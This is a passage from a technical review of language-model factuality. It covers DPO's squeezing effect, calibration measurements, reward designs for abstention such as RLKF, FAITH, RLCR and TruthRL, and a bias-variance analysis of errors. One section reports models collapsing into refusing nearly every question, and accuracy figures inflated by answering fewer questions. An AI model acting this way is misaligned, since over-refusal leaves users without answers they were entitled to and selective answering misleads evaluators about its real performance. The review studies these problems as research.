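| Melbourne | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| Perth | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Lowering Perth's probability is correct, since Perth is not the capital, but it makes the model more confident in Sydney, another wrong answer. Perth's probability was only 0.01, so most of Sydney's gain comes from Canberra and Melbourne. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. A second step of the same strength would raise Sydney to 0.89 and cut Canberra to 0.08. If the model had favoured Canberra, the same step would have raised the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.80.

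Lowering the probability of "Sydney" works much better, because the model had given it a lot of probability to redistribute. This is one argument for on-policy negatives, which are more likely to contain the mistakes the model makes.

The last column adds the other half of DPO, the push on the chosen answer. When both pushes act at the same point in the same text, the terms that depend on $p_i$ cancel, so only the scores for Canberra and Perth change, and Sydney loses probability. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but expect squeezing to dominate when the chosen and rejected responses are dissimilar.

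A proof for a simplified model shows that the rejected answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains it. This squeezing is usually stronger when the rejected answer is already improbable. When the model puts most of its probability on one answer, all the others tend to lose probability.

They also looked for the effect in small language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both eventually became less probable, while the model's most likely next tokens became much more probable. In one experiment, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, faster than that of the chosen responses rose during SFT.

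Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced squeezing in a simulation with three answers. They treat squeezing as another name for likelihood displacement, but displacement is an observed fall in probability and squeezing is one explanation for it.

Some evidence suggests that the explanation for a single training step may not hold for a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and collected the final model's responses to new prompts. They then calculated whether the push on rejected answers had been moving earlier versions of the model towards those responses. For prompts like those in the training data, they found no clear sign that it had, and the push on chosen answers accounted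 for most of the movement. For prompts from another dataset, the push on rejected answers moved the model away from the final responses early in training and towards them only later.

This test measures movement towards particular responses, not confidence, so it does not rule out squeezing. But it suggests that the four-answer table poorly predicts the combined effect of thousands of training steps.

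### What squeezing predicts for synthetic negatives

A model often assigns lower probability to synthetic errors than to its own errors, as Kim and colleagues' audio model did before training. According to Ren and Sutherland's account, lowering the probability of such unlikely text even further should cause more squeezing.

The form of the corruption should also matter. Take the pair in which the correct answer says building in Canberra began in 1913 and the corrupted one says 1923, and suppose the model favours 1908. The two answers have the same text up to the year, so training raises one answer's probability and lowers the other's at the same point, as in the last column of the table. 1913 should become more likely and 1923 less likely, and 1908 should also lose some probability.

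After the year, the two answers no longer share the same preceding text, so the pushes don't cancel exactly, though they should still mostly cancel if the rest of the wording is the same. If the corrupting model has rewritten the whole answer, much less cancels, and training may strengthen whatever the model already favoured. If squeezing occurs, near-copies should therefore be safer than loose rewrites. F-DPO's prompt allows both.

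This is a prediction from the theory, not a measured result. A direct test would train one model on near-copies and another on loose rewrites of the same facts. It would track the chosen answer, the rejected answer and the model's original favourite, and report separately on questions where that favourite was wrong.

Two proposed remedies reduce how hard DPO pushes down rejected responses that are already improbable. Ren and Sutherland add the rejected responses to the SFT data, so that they are no longer improbable when DPO begins. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. Neither figure measures truthfulness. On factuality data, where the rejected responses are false, this remedy would first train the model to give false answers, and DPO would then have to undo that training.

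Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, instead multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a weight:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets the level below which a response counts as easy to reject, and $\tau$ controls how gradually the weight changes. With a floor of −3 and $\tau$ at 1, a response averaging −1 gets a weight of 0.88, and one averaging −6 gets 0.05. They report better calibration than with standard DPO, but for models that describe images and answer questions about them, not for corrupted factual text.

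### Calibration after preference training

Xiao and colleagues measured calibration in four open models already trained with DPO or RLHF, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other sets, one on medicine and one on elementary science. ECE ranged from 0.142 for Vicuna-7B to 0.201 for Mistral-7B, and the models were mostly overconfident. Tulu 3, a DPO-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, answered 62% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.195. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 82%.

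Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because their calibration was poor. They left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B because it was fairly well calibrated in their tests and because its training stages were not clearly separated. The results therefore show that preference-trained models can be badly calibrated, but they don't establish how common this is, although the paper describes it as universal.

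Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same 35,000 examples, then tested it on seven tasks, including reading comprehension, school mathematics and trivia. The table gives averages over the seven:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Online (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
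| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO reduced average ECE by more than a quarter, which conflicts with the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". DPO's lower AUROC partly supports the claim, but GRPO improved slightly on both measures.

Xie and colleagues attribute DPO's lower ECE to its higher accuracy. If a model is almost always close to 100% confident, any gain in accuracy narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Higher accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.3% while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172.

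On TriviaQA, after DPO, the model gave the least confident 40% of its answers almost no chance of being right, although 14% to 27% of the answers in each bin were correct. It was almost certain about the most confident half, where accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%. Before training, it had also been almost certain about many answers in the middle bins, where fewer than half were correct. DPO thus lowered ECE by moving some wrong answers from near-certainty to near-zero confidence, without producing many moderate confidence values.

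The fall in AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, the mathematics task, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Average AUROC over the other six tasks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. In the DPO pairs for GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected response was an empty string, so those pairs did not contrast a correct answer with a plausible error. In the tasks with fixed options, the rejected response was a random wrong label in the same position as the correct one, where the two pushes should cancel. The experiment is therefore a weak test of squeezing.

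The two studies also differ in their starting models and training data. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning and was poorly calibrated before Xie and colleagues trained it, so DPO may have had little room to make its calibration worse. They trained it on correct answers to the kinds of question used in the tests. The models in Xiao and colleagues' study learned from general preference data, in which the chosen response may not be the accurate one.

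### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides every score by a number $T$ before softmax. Developers choose $T$ using questions with known answers. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest equally among the other three, a $T$ of 2 lowers the 0.90 to 0.63. The options stay in the same order, so accuracy does not change.

Xiao and colleagues compared this with two kinds of extra training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. *Calibration-aware fine-tuning* (CFT) is SFT on the correct answer letters. *Regularised CFT* (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, and adds a penalty when confidence differs from the accuracy of answers in the same bin. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

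| Model | After DPO or RLHF | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 (62%) | 0.113 (62%) | 0.024 (64%) | 0.090 (83%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 (43%) | 0.060 (43%) | 0.038 (45%) | 0.047 (60%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 (62%) | 0.067 (62%) | 0.054 (66%) | 0.099 (85%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 (63%) | 0.080 (63%) | 0.065 (65%) | 0.098 (83%) |

CFT had the lowest ECE for every model, and accuracy rose slightly. A judge model comparing written answers side by side preferred the CFT model's answer to the original model's 46% to 62% of the time, so the extra training did little damage to general quality.

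CFT's advantage was less consistent in other tests. On ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions, temperature scaling did better for Vicuna and about equally well for Tulu. On the original questions, temperature scaling did better for all four models when Xiao and colleagues measured the calibration of every option's probability, rather than just the top option's.

RCFT's large accuracy gains were mostly limited to the kinds of question in its training data. Tulu gained 21 points on those questions but only 2 on ARC-Challenge.

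Xiao and colleagues varied the weight on RCFT's calibration penalty, $\lambda$. These are the results for Tulu:

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.154 |
| 1 (main results) | 83.4% | 0.090 |
| 1.8 | 43.7% | 0.018 |
| Penalty alone | 24.8% | 0.0002 |

They conclude that a moderate weight, such as 1, can balance accuracy and calibration. But for Tulu, a weight of 1 lowered accuracy by six points and did not improve ECE. OLMo and Mistral also lost accuracy, with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna became better calibrated at that setting, with ECE falling from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. ECE needs a second measure beside it because a model that guesses at random among four options, with 25% confidence each time, is almost perfectly calibrated, as the last row of the table shows.

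SFT was also the most effective method in Xie and colleagues' experiment, where it cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. For mathematics and trivia, they trained on correct answers sampled from the model itself. Training on GSM8K's original solutions lowered accuracy on that task from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The main drawback was a 1.7-point drop in accuracy on TriviaQA. The method also requires questions with known answers, which are easier to collect for trivia than for biographies or advice.

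Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to search. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents for a TriviaQA question only when its confidence was below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the original model looked up rose only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. For the SFT version, the share rose from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, that version looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from looking up all of them.

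### F-DPO's effect on calibration

Chaduvula and colleagues evaluated F-DPO with factuality and helpfulness scores, hallucination rates, win rates and TruthfulQA. None of these measures calibration, so whether F-DPO improves it is untested. More extreme probabilities alone can raise the MC2 score on TruthfulQA, so F-DPO's higher score doesn't show that calibration improved.

Existing evidence does not settle whether F-DPO would improve or worsen calibration. F-DPO starts from models already tuned as assistants, as did Xie and colleagues' experiment, in which DPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE). But F-DPO's margin pushes the model to separate preferred and rejected answers much more than standard DPO does, which could make its probabilities more extreme.

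A test of how F-DPO affects confidence could compare each model's answers to short factual questions before and after training. It would need to measure AUROC as well as ECE, because ECE can fall when only accuracy changes. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 70% while confidence stayed at 90% for every answer, ECE would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. AUROC would stay at 0.5, because the model would be as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones.

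## Teaching a model to say it does not know

A preference pair with one right and one wrong answer cannot teach a model *abstention* (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"). The DPO loss depends only on the two responses in the pair, so it does not favour abstaining over guessing. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 0.70, Canberra 0.20 and "I don't know" 0.10, and one training step raises Canberra's score by 1 and lowers Sydney's by 1. The probabilities become 0.29, 0.60 and 0.11. Canberra is now the most likely answer, but abstaining is hardly more likely than before. The pair would train the model to name a city even if it had no information about the answer.

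Adding abstentions to the data does not help if the labels are binary, because an abstention should rank below a correct answer and above a false one. A judge might give an abstention the same label as a correct answer, since it makes no false claim. F-DPO's judge must reject vague answers, so it might give an abstention the same label as a false answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

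Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that the usual way of grading models then encourages them to guess. For pretraining, they compare generating statements with the easier task of recognising valid ones:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate from using the model's own probabilities to sort valid statements from random false ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated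 model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a poor model of the training text.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. Most tests, however, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give an abstention partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing hallucinations.

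A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This exceeds 0, the score for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 67% | −0.2 |
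| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. (They pair a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) A single model can then adjust to the stated threshold and score best at every threshold, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best for some penalties and a bold one for others.

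The argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much benchmark scores influence any developer's training or how many hallucinations would disappear if the tests changed. A later version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the emphasis on grading.

### Preference pairs with three outcomes

Preference data can include abstention by ranking a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. An early method of this kind was reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, tested on Llama-2-7B-chat. They sampled several answers to each question and let the number of correct ones decide which two outcomes to compare:

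| Correct samples | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Some | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| None | Refusal | Wrong answer |

The middle row pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Even if only one sample in ten is correct, this pair trains the model to answer, although a guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose points on average under every nonzero penalty in the earlier table.

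For questions without a reference answer, Xu and colleagues ranked answering above refusing if more than half of the model's samples gave the same answer, and refusing above answering otherwise. A model that wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital in nine of ten samples would therefore learn to keep answering.

They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used it to train the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the results on arithmetic, where training used correct answers, and on GSM8K school mathematics, where it relied on agreement. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

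| Test | Model | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Before training | 36.1% | 4.5% | 59.4% |
| Arithmetic | With a cautious system prompt | 24.1% | 44.9% | 31.0% |
| Arithmetic | RLKF | 31.9% | 56.2% | 11.9% |
| GSM8K | Before training | 24.6% | 1.6% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K | With a cautious system prompt | 10.4% | 53.9% | 35.7% |
| GSM8K | RLKF | 17.0% | 42.6% | 40.4% |

On arithmetic, the model learned fairly well which questions to refuse. The drop in correct answers equaled 8% of the additional refusals, compared with about 38% if the model had refused at random. On GSM8K, the figure was 19%, compared with 25% for random refusal. Most of the drop in errors there came from answering fewer questions, and the model lost almost a third of its correct answers.

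### FAITH

A more recent method tells the model how much it seems to know before it answers. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, sample six answers to each training question and check whether any is correct. They also calculate the *semantic entropy* of the answers:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

Each $c$ is a distinct meaning, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count together. The entropy is zero when all six answers mean the same thing. The two checks define four states, which Dong and colleagues describe in terms of knowledge and honesty:

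| Any correct answer? | Entropy | State |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Zero | Has knowledge, honest |
| Yes | Above zero | Has knowledge, not honest |
| No | Zero | Lacks knowledge, honest |
| No | Above zero | Lacks knowledge, not honest |

FAITH uses "honest" in an unusual sense, to mean consistent. A model that answers "Sydney" all six times is in the third state and therefore counts as honest.

FAITH puts the state into the prompt in words and fine-tunes the model to give the reference answer. It then applies PPO with the reward

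$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}] + u(s)$$

where $u(s)$ is +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the state $s$. Finally, another model revises the answer using passages from Wikipedia. At test time, a trained classifier predicts the state, so there is no need to sample six answers.

As written, this reward does not encourage the model to abstain. The state is assigned to the question, so $u(s)$ adds the same amount whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or refuses. A refusal and a wrong answer therefore earn the same total, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The fine-tuning stage does not encourage refusals either, because its target is the reference answer in all four states.

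Results for Llama-3-8B are averages over three question sets. "Precision" is the share of correct answers among the questions the model is judged to know. "Truthfulness" is the share of all questions that the model either is judged to know and answers correctly, or is judged not to know and declines to answer.

| Training | Precision | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.5% | 38.2% |
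| Fine-tuning with numerical uncertainty in the prompt | 70.2% | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the state in words | 72.3% | 44.5% |
| The same, then PPO | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| Full FAITH, with Wikipedia passages | 74.3% | 45.7% |

Most of the gain came from including some measure of uncertainty in the prompt. Describing the uncertainty in words added about two points of precision, and PPO added another 1.5.

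When Amatya and colleagues reran FAITH without the Wikipedia stage, PPO raised precision by an average of 0.33 points across four datasets, compared with 1.20 in the original paper. Their PPO run made only about a fifth of a full pass through the data, which may explain some of the shortfall. The model refused at most 0.03% of questions in any dataset, although the classifier had marked 17% to 56% of them as unknown. FAITH may help a model express what it knows, but there is no evidence from this run that it teaches a model to abstain.

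### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but makes it state how confident it is. A user or program can then ignore answers below any chosen threshold. For this to work, the reward must be highest, on average, when the model states its true confidence. Formulas with this property, such as the Brier score, are called *proper scoring rules*.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR, has the model write an answer and a confidence $q$, and pays

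$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The final term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
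| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Since honestly reported confidence gives an average reward of $p^2$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it gives Canberra a 60% chance and Sydney 30%, the average rewards for reporting those confidences are 0.36 and 0.09. A deliberately false answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model gains nothing by giving one.

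Under some other proper scoring rules, a model could score higher by giving a deliberately false answer with zero confidence than by giving its best answer. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$ on average, while the false answer earns 0. The false answer would score higher whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule that limits the size of the penalty.

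They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, removing some of the supporting paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correctness. "Other tasks" is the average across six datasets outside the training data.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
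| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Much of that improvement in calibration is possible without changing the reward, since a separate classifier that predicts the mistakes of the model trained with the original reward reached an ECE of 0.07. RLCR had a larger advantage over the classifier on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 0.21 against 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

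For a version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suggest that the extra fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

### A separate reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *TruthRL* trains the model with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for all responses sampled for the same question. If two of four sampled responses are wrong and the other two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions become more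 likely and the wrong answers less likely. A binary reward of −1 for anything except a correct answer would give all four responses the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Under Wei and colleagues' formula, the reward discourages abstention only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones in a group. They say it does so in any group containing a correct answer, but in a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the average reward is −0.25. The abstention scores 0, which is above that average, so it becomes more likely.

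They trained models on a question-answering benchmark called CRAG and tested them on it and three others. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with abstentions calculated from the other two figures:

| Documents supplied? | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| No | Binary reward | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
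| Yes | None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| Yes | Binary reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |

TruthRL more than halved the error rate both with and without documents. Compared with the binary reward, it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points without documents and 7.8 points with them. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by about 10 points in both settings.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. Raising it from −0.5 to +0.5 increased abstentions from 15.4% to 33.7% and reduced wrong answers from 26.9% to 15.8%. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they score models by accuracy minus error rate, which counts an abstention as 0, just as that reward does. The right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6, ahead of 49.2 for the one trained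 with 0.

Xu and colleagues had already tried rewards of +1, 0 and −1 as a baseline in 2024, and the baseline did worse than RLKF. On arithmetic, the model trained with it got 27.6% of questions right and 32.4% wrong. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, however, TruthRL beat RLKF. The studies used different models, tasks and training algorithms, so the result evidently depends on more than the reward.

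### When models refuse too much

A model can avoid errors by refusing questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to every training question it failed in all 256 attempts. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 83.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a math benchmark that was not part of the training. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. When trained with TruthRL instead, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

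Reinforcement learning can also train a model to refuse almost every question. KnowRL, a method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, attempting it averages a reward of $3p - 1$, which is better than refusing only when $p$ is above two thirds. In four of their five training runs, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions. In the fifth, which combined preliminary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, it refused 0.2%. All five runs used these three reward values, so the values alone did not determine how often the model refused.

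A collapse into refusal is hard to reverse. Once every sampled answer to a question is a refusal, all the samples receive the same reward for correctness, so the question gives GRPO no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this problem.

Accuracy scores that leave out refusals can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. KnowRL's published model refused 93.0% of 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while the model it started from refused 10.2%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the model attempted so few questions. FLAME had a similar but milder effect in Amatya and colleagues' tests, raising accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5% while lowering the share of all questions answered correctly from 3.4%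 to 3.2%.

Some newer methods adjust the reward for refusing. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) first sets the reward for refusing to one minus the model's estimated chance of answering the question correctly, so refusing earns less on questions the model can usually answer. It then lowers this reward if the model refuses too often and raises it if the model refuses too rarely. For questions that have no answer as posed, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives extra reward when the model correctly explains what is missing or unclear.

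### How often models guess in practice

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures guessing with a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, counted only among those it does not answer correctly. The rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that never abstains scores 100% however few mistakes it makes, and one that abstains on every question scores 0%.

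In spring 2026, according to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions on the same test correctly, the highest accuracy then recorded. It gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the remaining questions instead of abstaining. It was therefore wrong on more than a third of all the questions and abstained on only about one in twenty.

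## Measuring consistent and inconsistent errors

Two models can get the same number of questions wrong in different ways. One might give the same wrong answer every time (bias), while the other's answers change between attempts (variance). Taking the most common of several answers may correct the second model's errors, but it can't correct the first's. A hallucination rate based on one answer per question can't distinguish the two models, so the test needs several answers to each question.

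### Splitting one model's error into bias and variance

Statisticians have long divided prediction error into bias and variance. In the classical version, they train many models, with different random seeds or samples of data, and compare their predictions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one trained model fixed and compares its repeated answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model samples its words at random and the researchers vary the input, for example by changing the worked examples in the prompt.

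The two versions can classify the same mistake differently. Suppose developers train a model five times and ask each copy when construction of Canberra began. The copies answer 1909, 1911, 1912, 1915 and 1918, and each gives the same answer every time. The five years average 1913, the right answer, so the classical version counts all of the error as variance. The fixed-model version counts each copy's error as bias because it is consistent. This version is closer to the experience of users, who normally deal with only one copy.

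For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, the split can use the Brier score, extended from a single confidence value to the whole list:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The list $f$ has 1 for the answer the model gave on one attempt and 0 for the others, and $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over many attempts. Double bars denote the length of a vector, so each term is a sum of squared differences. A wrong answer has an error of 2 because two entries are off by 1.

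Hägele and colleagues' main measure is the share of error due to variance, which they call *error-incoherence*:

$$\text{variance share} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

The sums run over all questions $q_i$ in a test. Their main results use a similar formula based on cross-entropy, but they report the same overall pattern with the Brier form.

### Two models with the same error

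Suppose Model A answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. Model B is also correct 30% of the time but gives each of seven different wrong answers 10% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 | 0.7² + 7 × 0.1² = 0.56 |
| Variance | 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42 | 1 − (0.3² + 7 × 0.1²) = 0.84 |
| Error | 1.40 | 1.40 |
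| Variance share | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Most common answer | Wrong | Correct |

Majority voting, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one, therefore fixes Model B but makes Model A wrong almost every time. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the condition for voting to work as a *truth margin*:

$$\Delta = p - \kappa\,(1-p)$$

Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer and $\kappa$ the fraction of wrong answers that match the most common one. The margin, $p - (1-p)\kappa$, is the chance of a correct answer minus the chance of the most common wrong answer. It is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for Model A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for Model B. If the samples are independent, adding votes favours the correct answer when the margin is positive and the most common wrong answer when it is negative.

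Unlike voting, which can change the bias, averaging $E$ independent attempts leaves it the same and divides the variance by $E$. Hägele and colleagues observed this when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to graduate-level science questions. Averaging ten attempts would lower the error to about 1.02 for Model A and 0.64 for Model B. Model B still has bias because its average gives the correct answer only 30% of the weight, even though that answer would win a vote.

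The variance share also depends on accuracy. For single sampled answers to one question, the formula implies a share between $p$ and $(1+p)/2$. A model that is right 60% of the time and answers Sydney the rest of the time has a share of 0.6, the same as Model B, although its mistakes are identical. A model that is never right has a share below 0.5, even if it gives a different wrong answer on every attempt. The share is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy and the distribution of its wrong answers.

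### How the variance share changes with difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that required longer reasoning. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, but on the hardest questions variance's share of the error stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

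They take these results as evidence that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share is a ratio and does not measure the size of the error. A model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

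A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments do not rule out other conclusions. It focuses on the main experiment, which groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that these questions also differ in difficulty, and they partly address this by splitting the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had a higher variance share, with similar accuracy, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern.

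### Agreement across paraphrases

Another way to measure consistency is to reword the question. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define *paraphrase consistency* in three steps:

1. Write $k$ versions of a prompt that have the same meaning.
2. Have the model answer each one by always choosing its most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling.
3. Find the most common answer and calculate the share of versions that received it.

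$$\text{PC@}k(x) = \frac{\max_a \big|\{i : a_i = a\}\big|}{k}$$

In the formula, $a_i$ is the answer to version $i$ of prompt $x$. A model that answers "Canberra" to seven of ten versions scores 0.7, as does a model that answers "Sydney" to seven. The measure needs no reference answers, but it gives correct and incorrect answers the same score when they are equally consistent.

Flouro and Chadwick tested it on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, before and after compressing it with a method their company is developing. The method removes parameters in stages and trains what remains to imitate a larger model. They expected the compressed model to answer more consistently because it would have fewer redundant pathways.

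| Parameters removed | Agreement across paraphrases |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| 14.9% | 51.8% |
| 32.1% | 55.9% |
| 45.7% | 46.4% |
| 61.8% | 51.4% |

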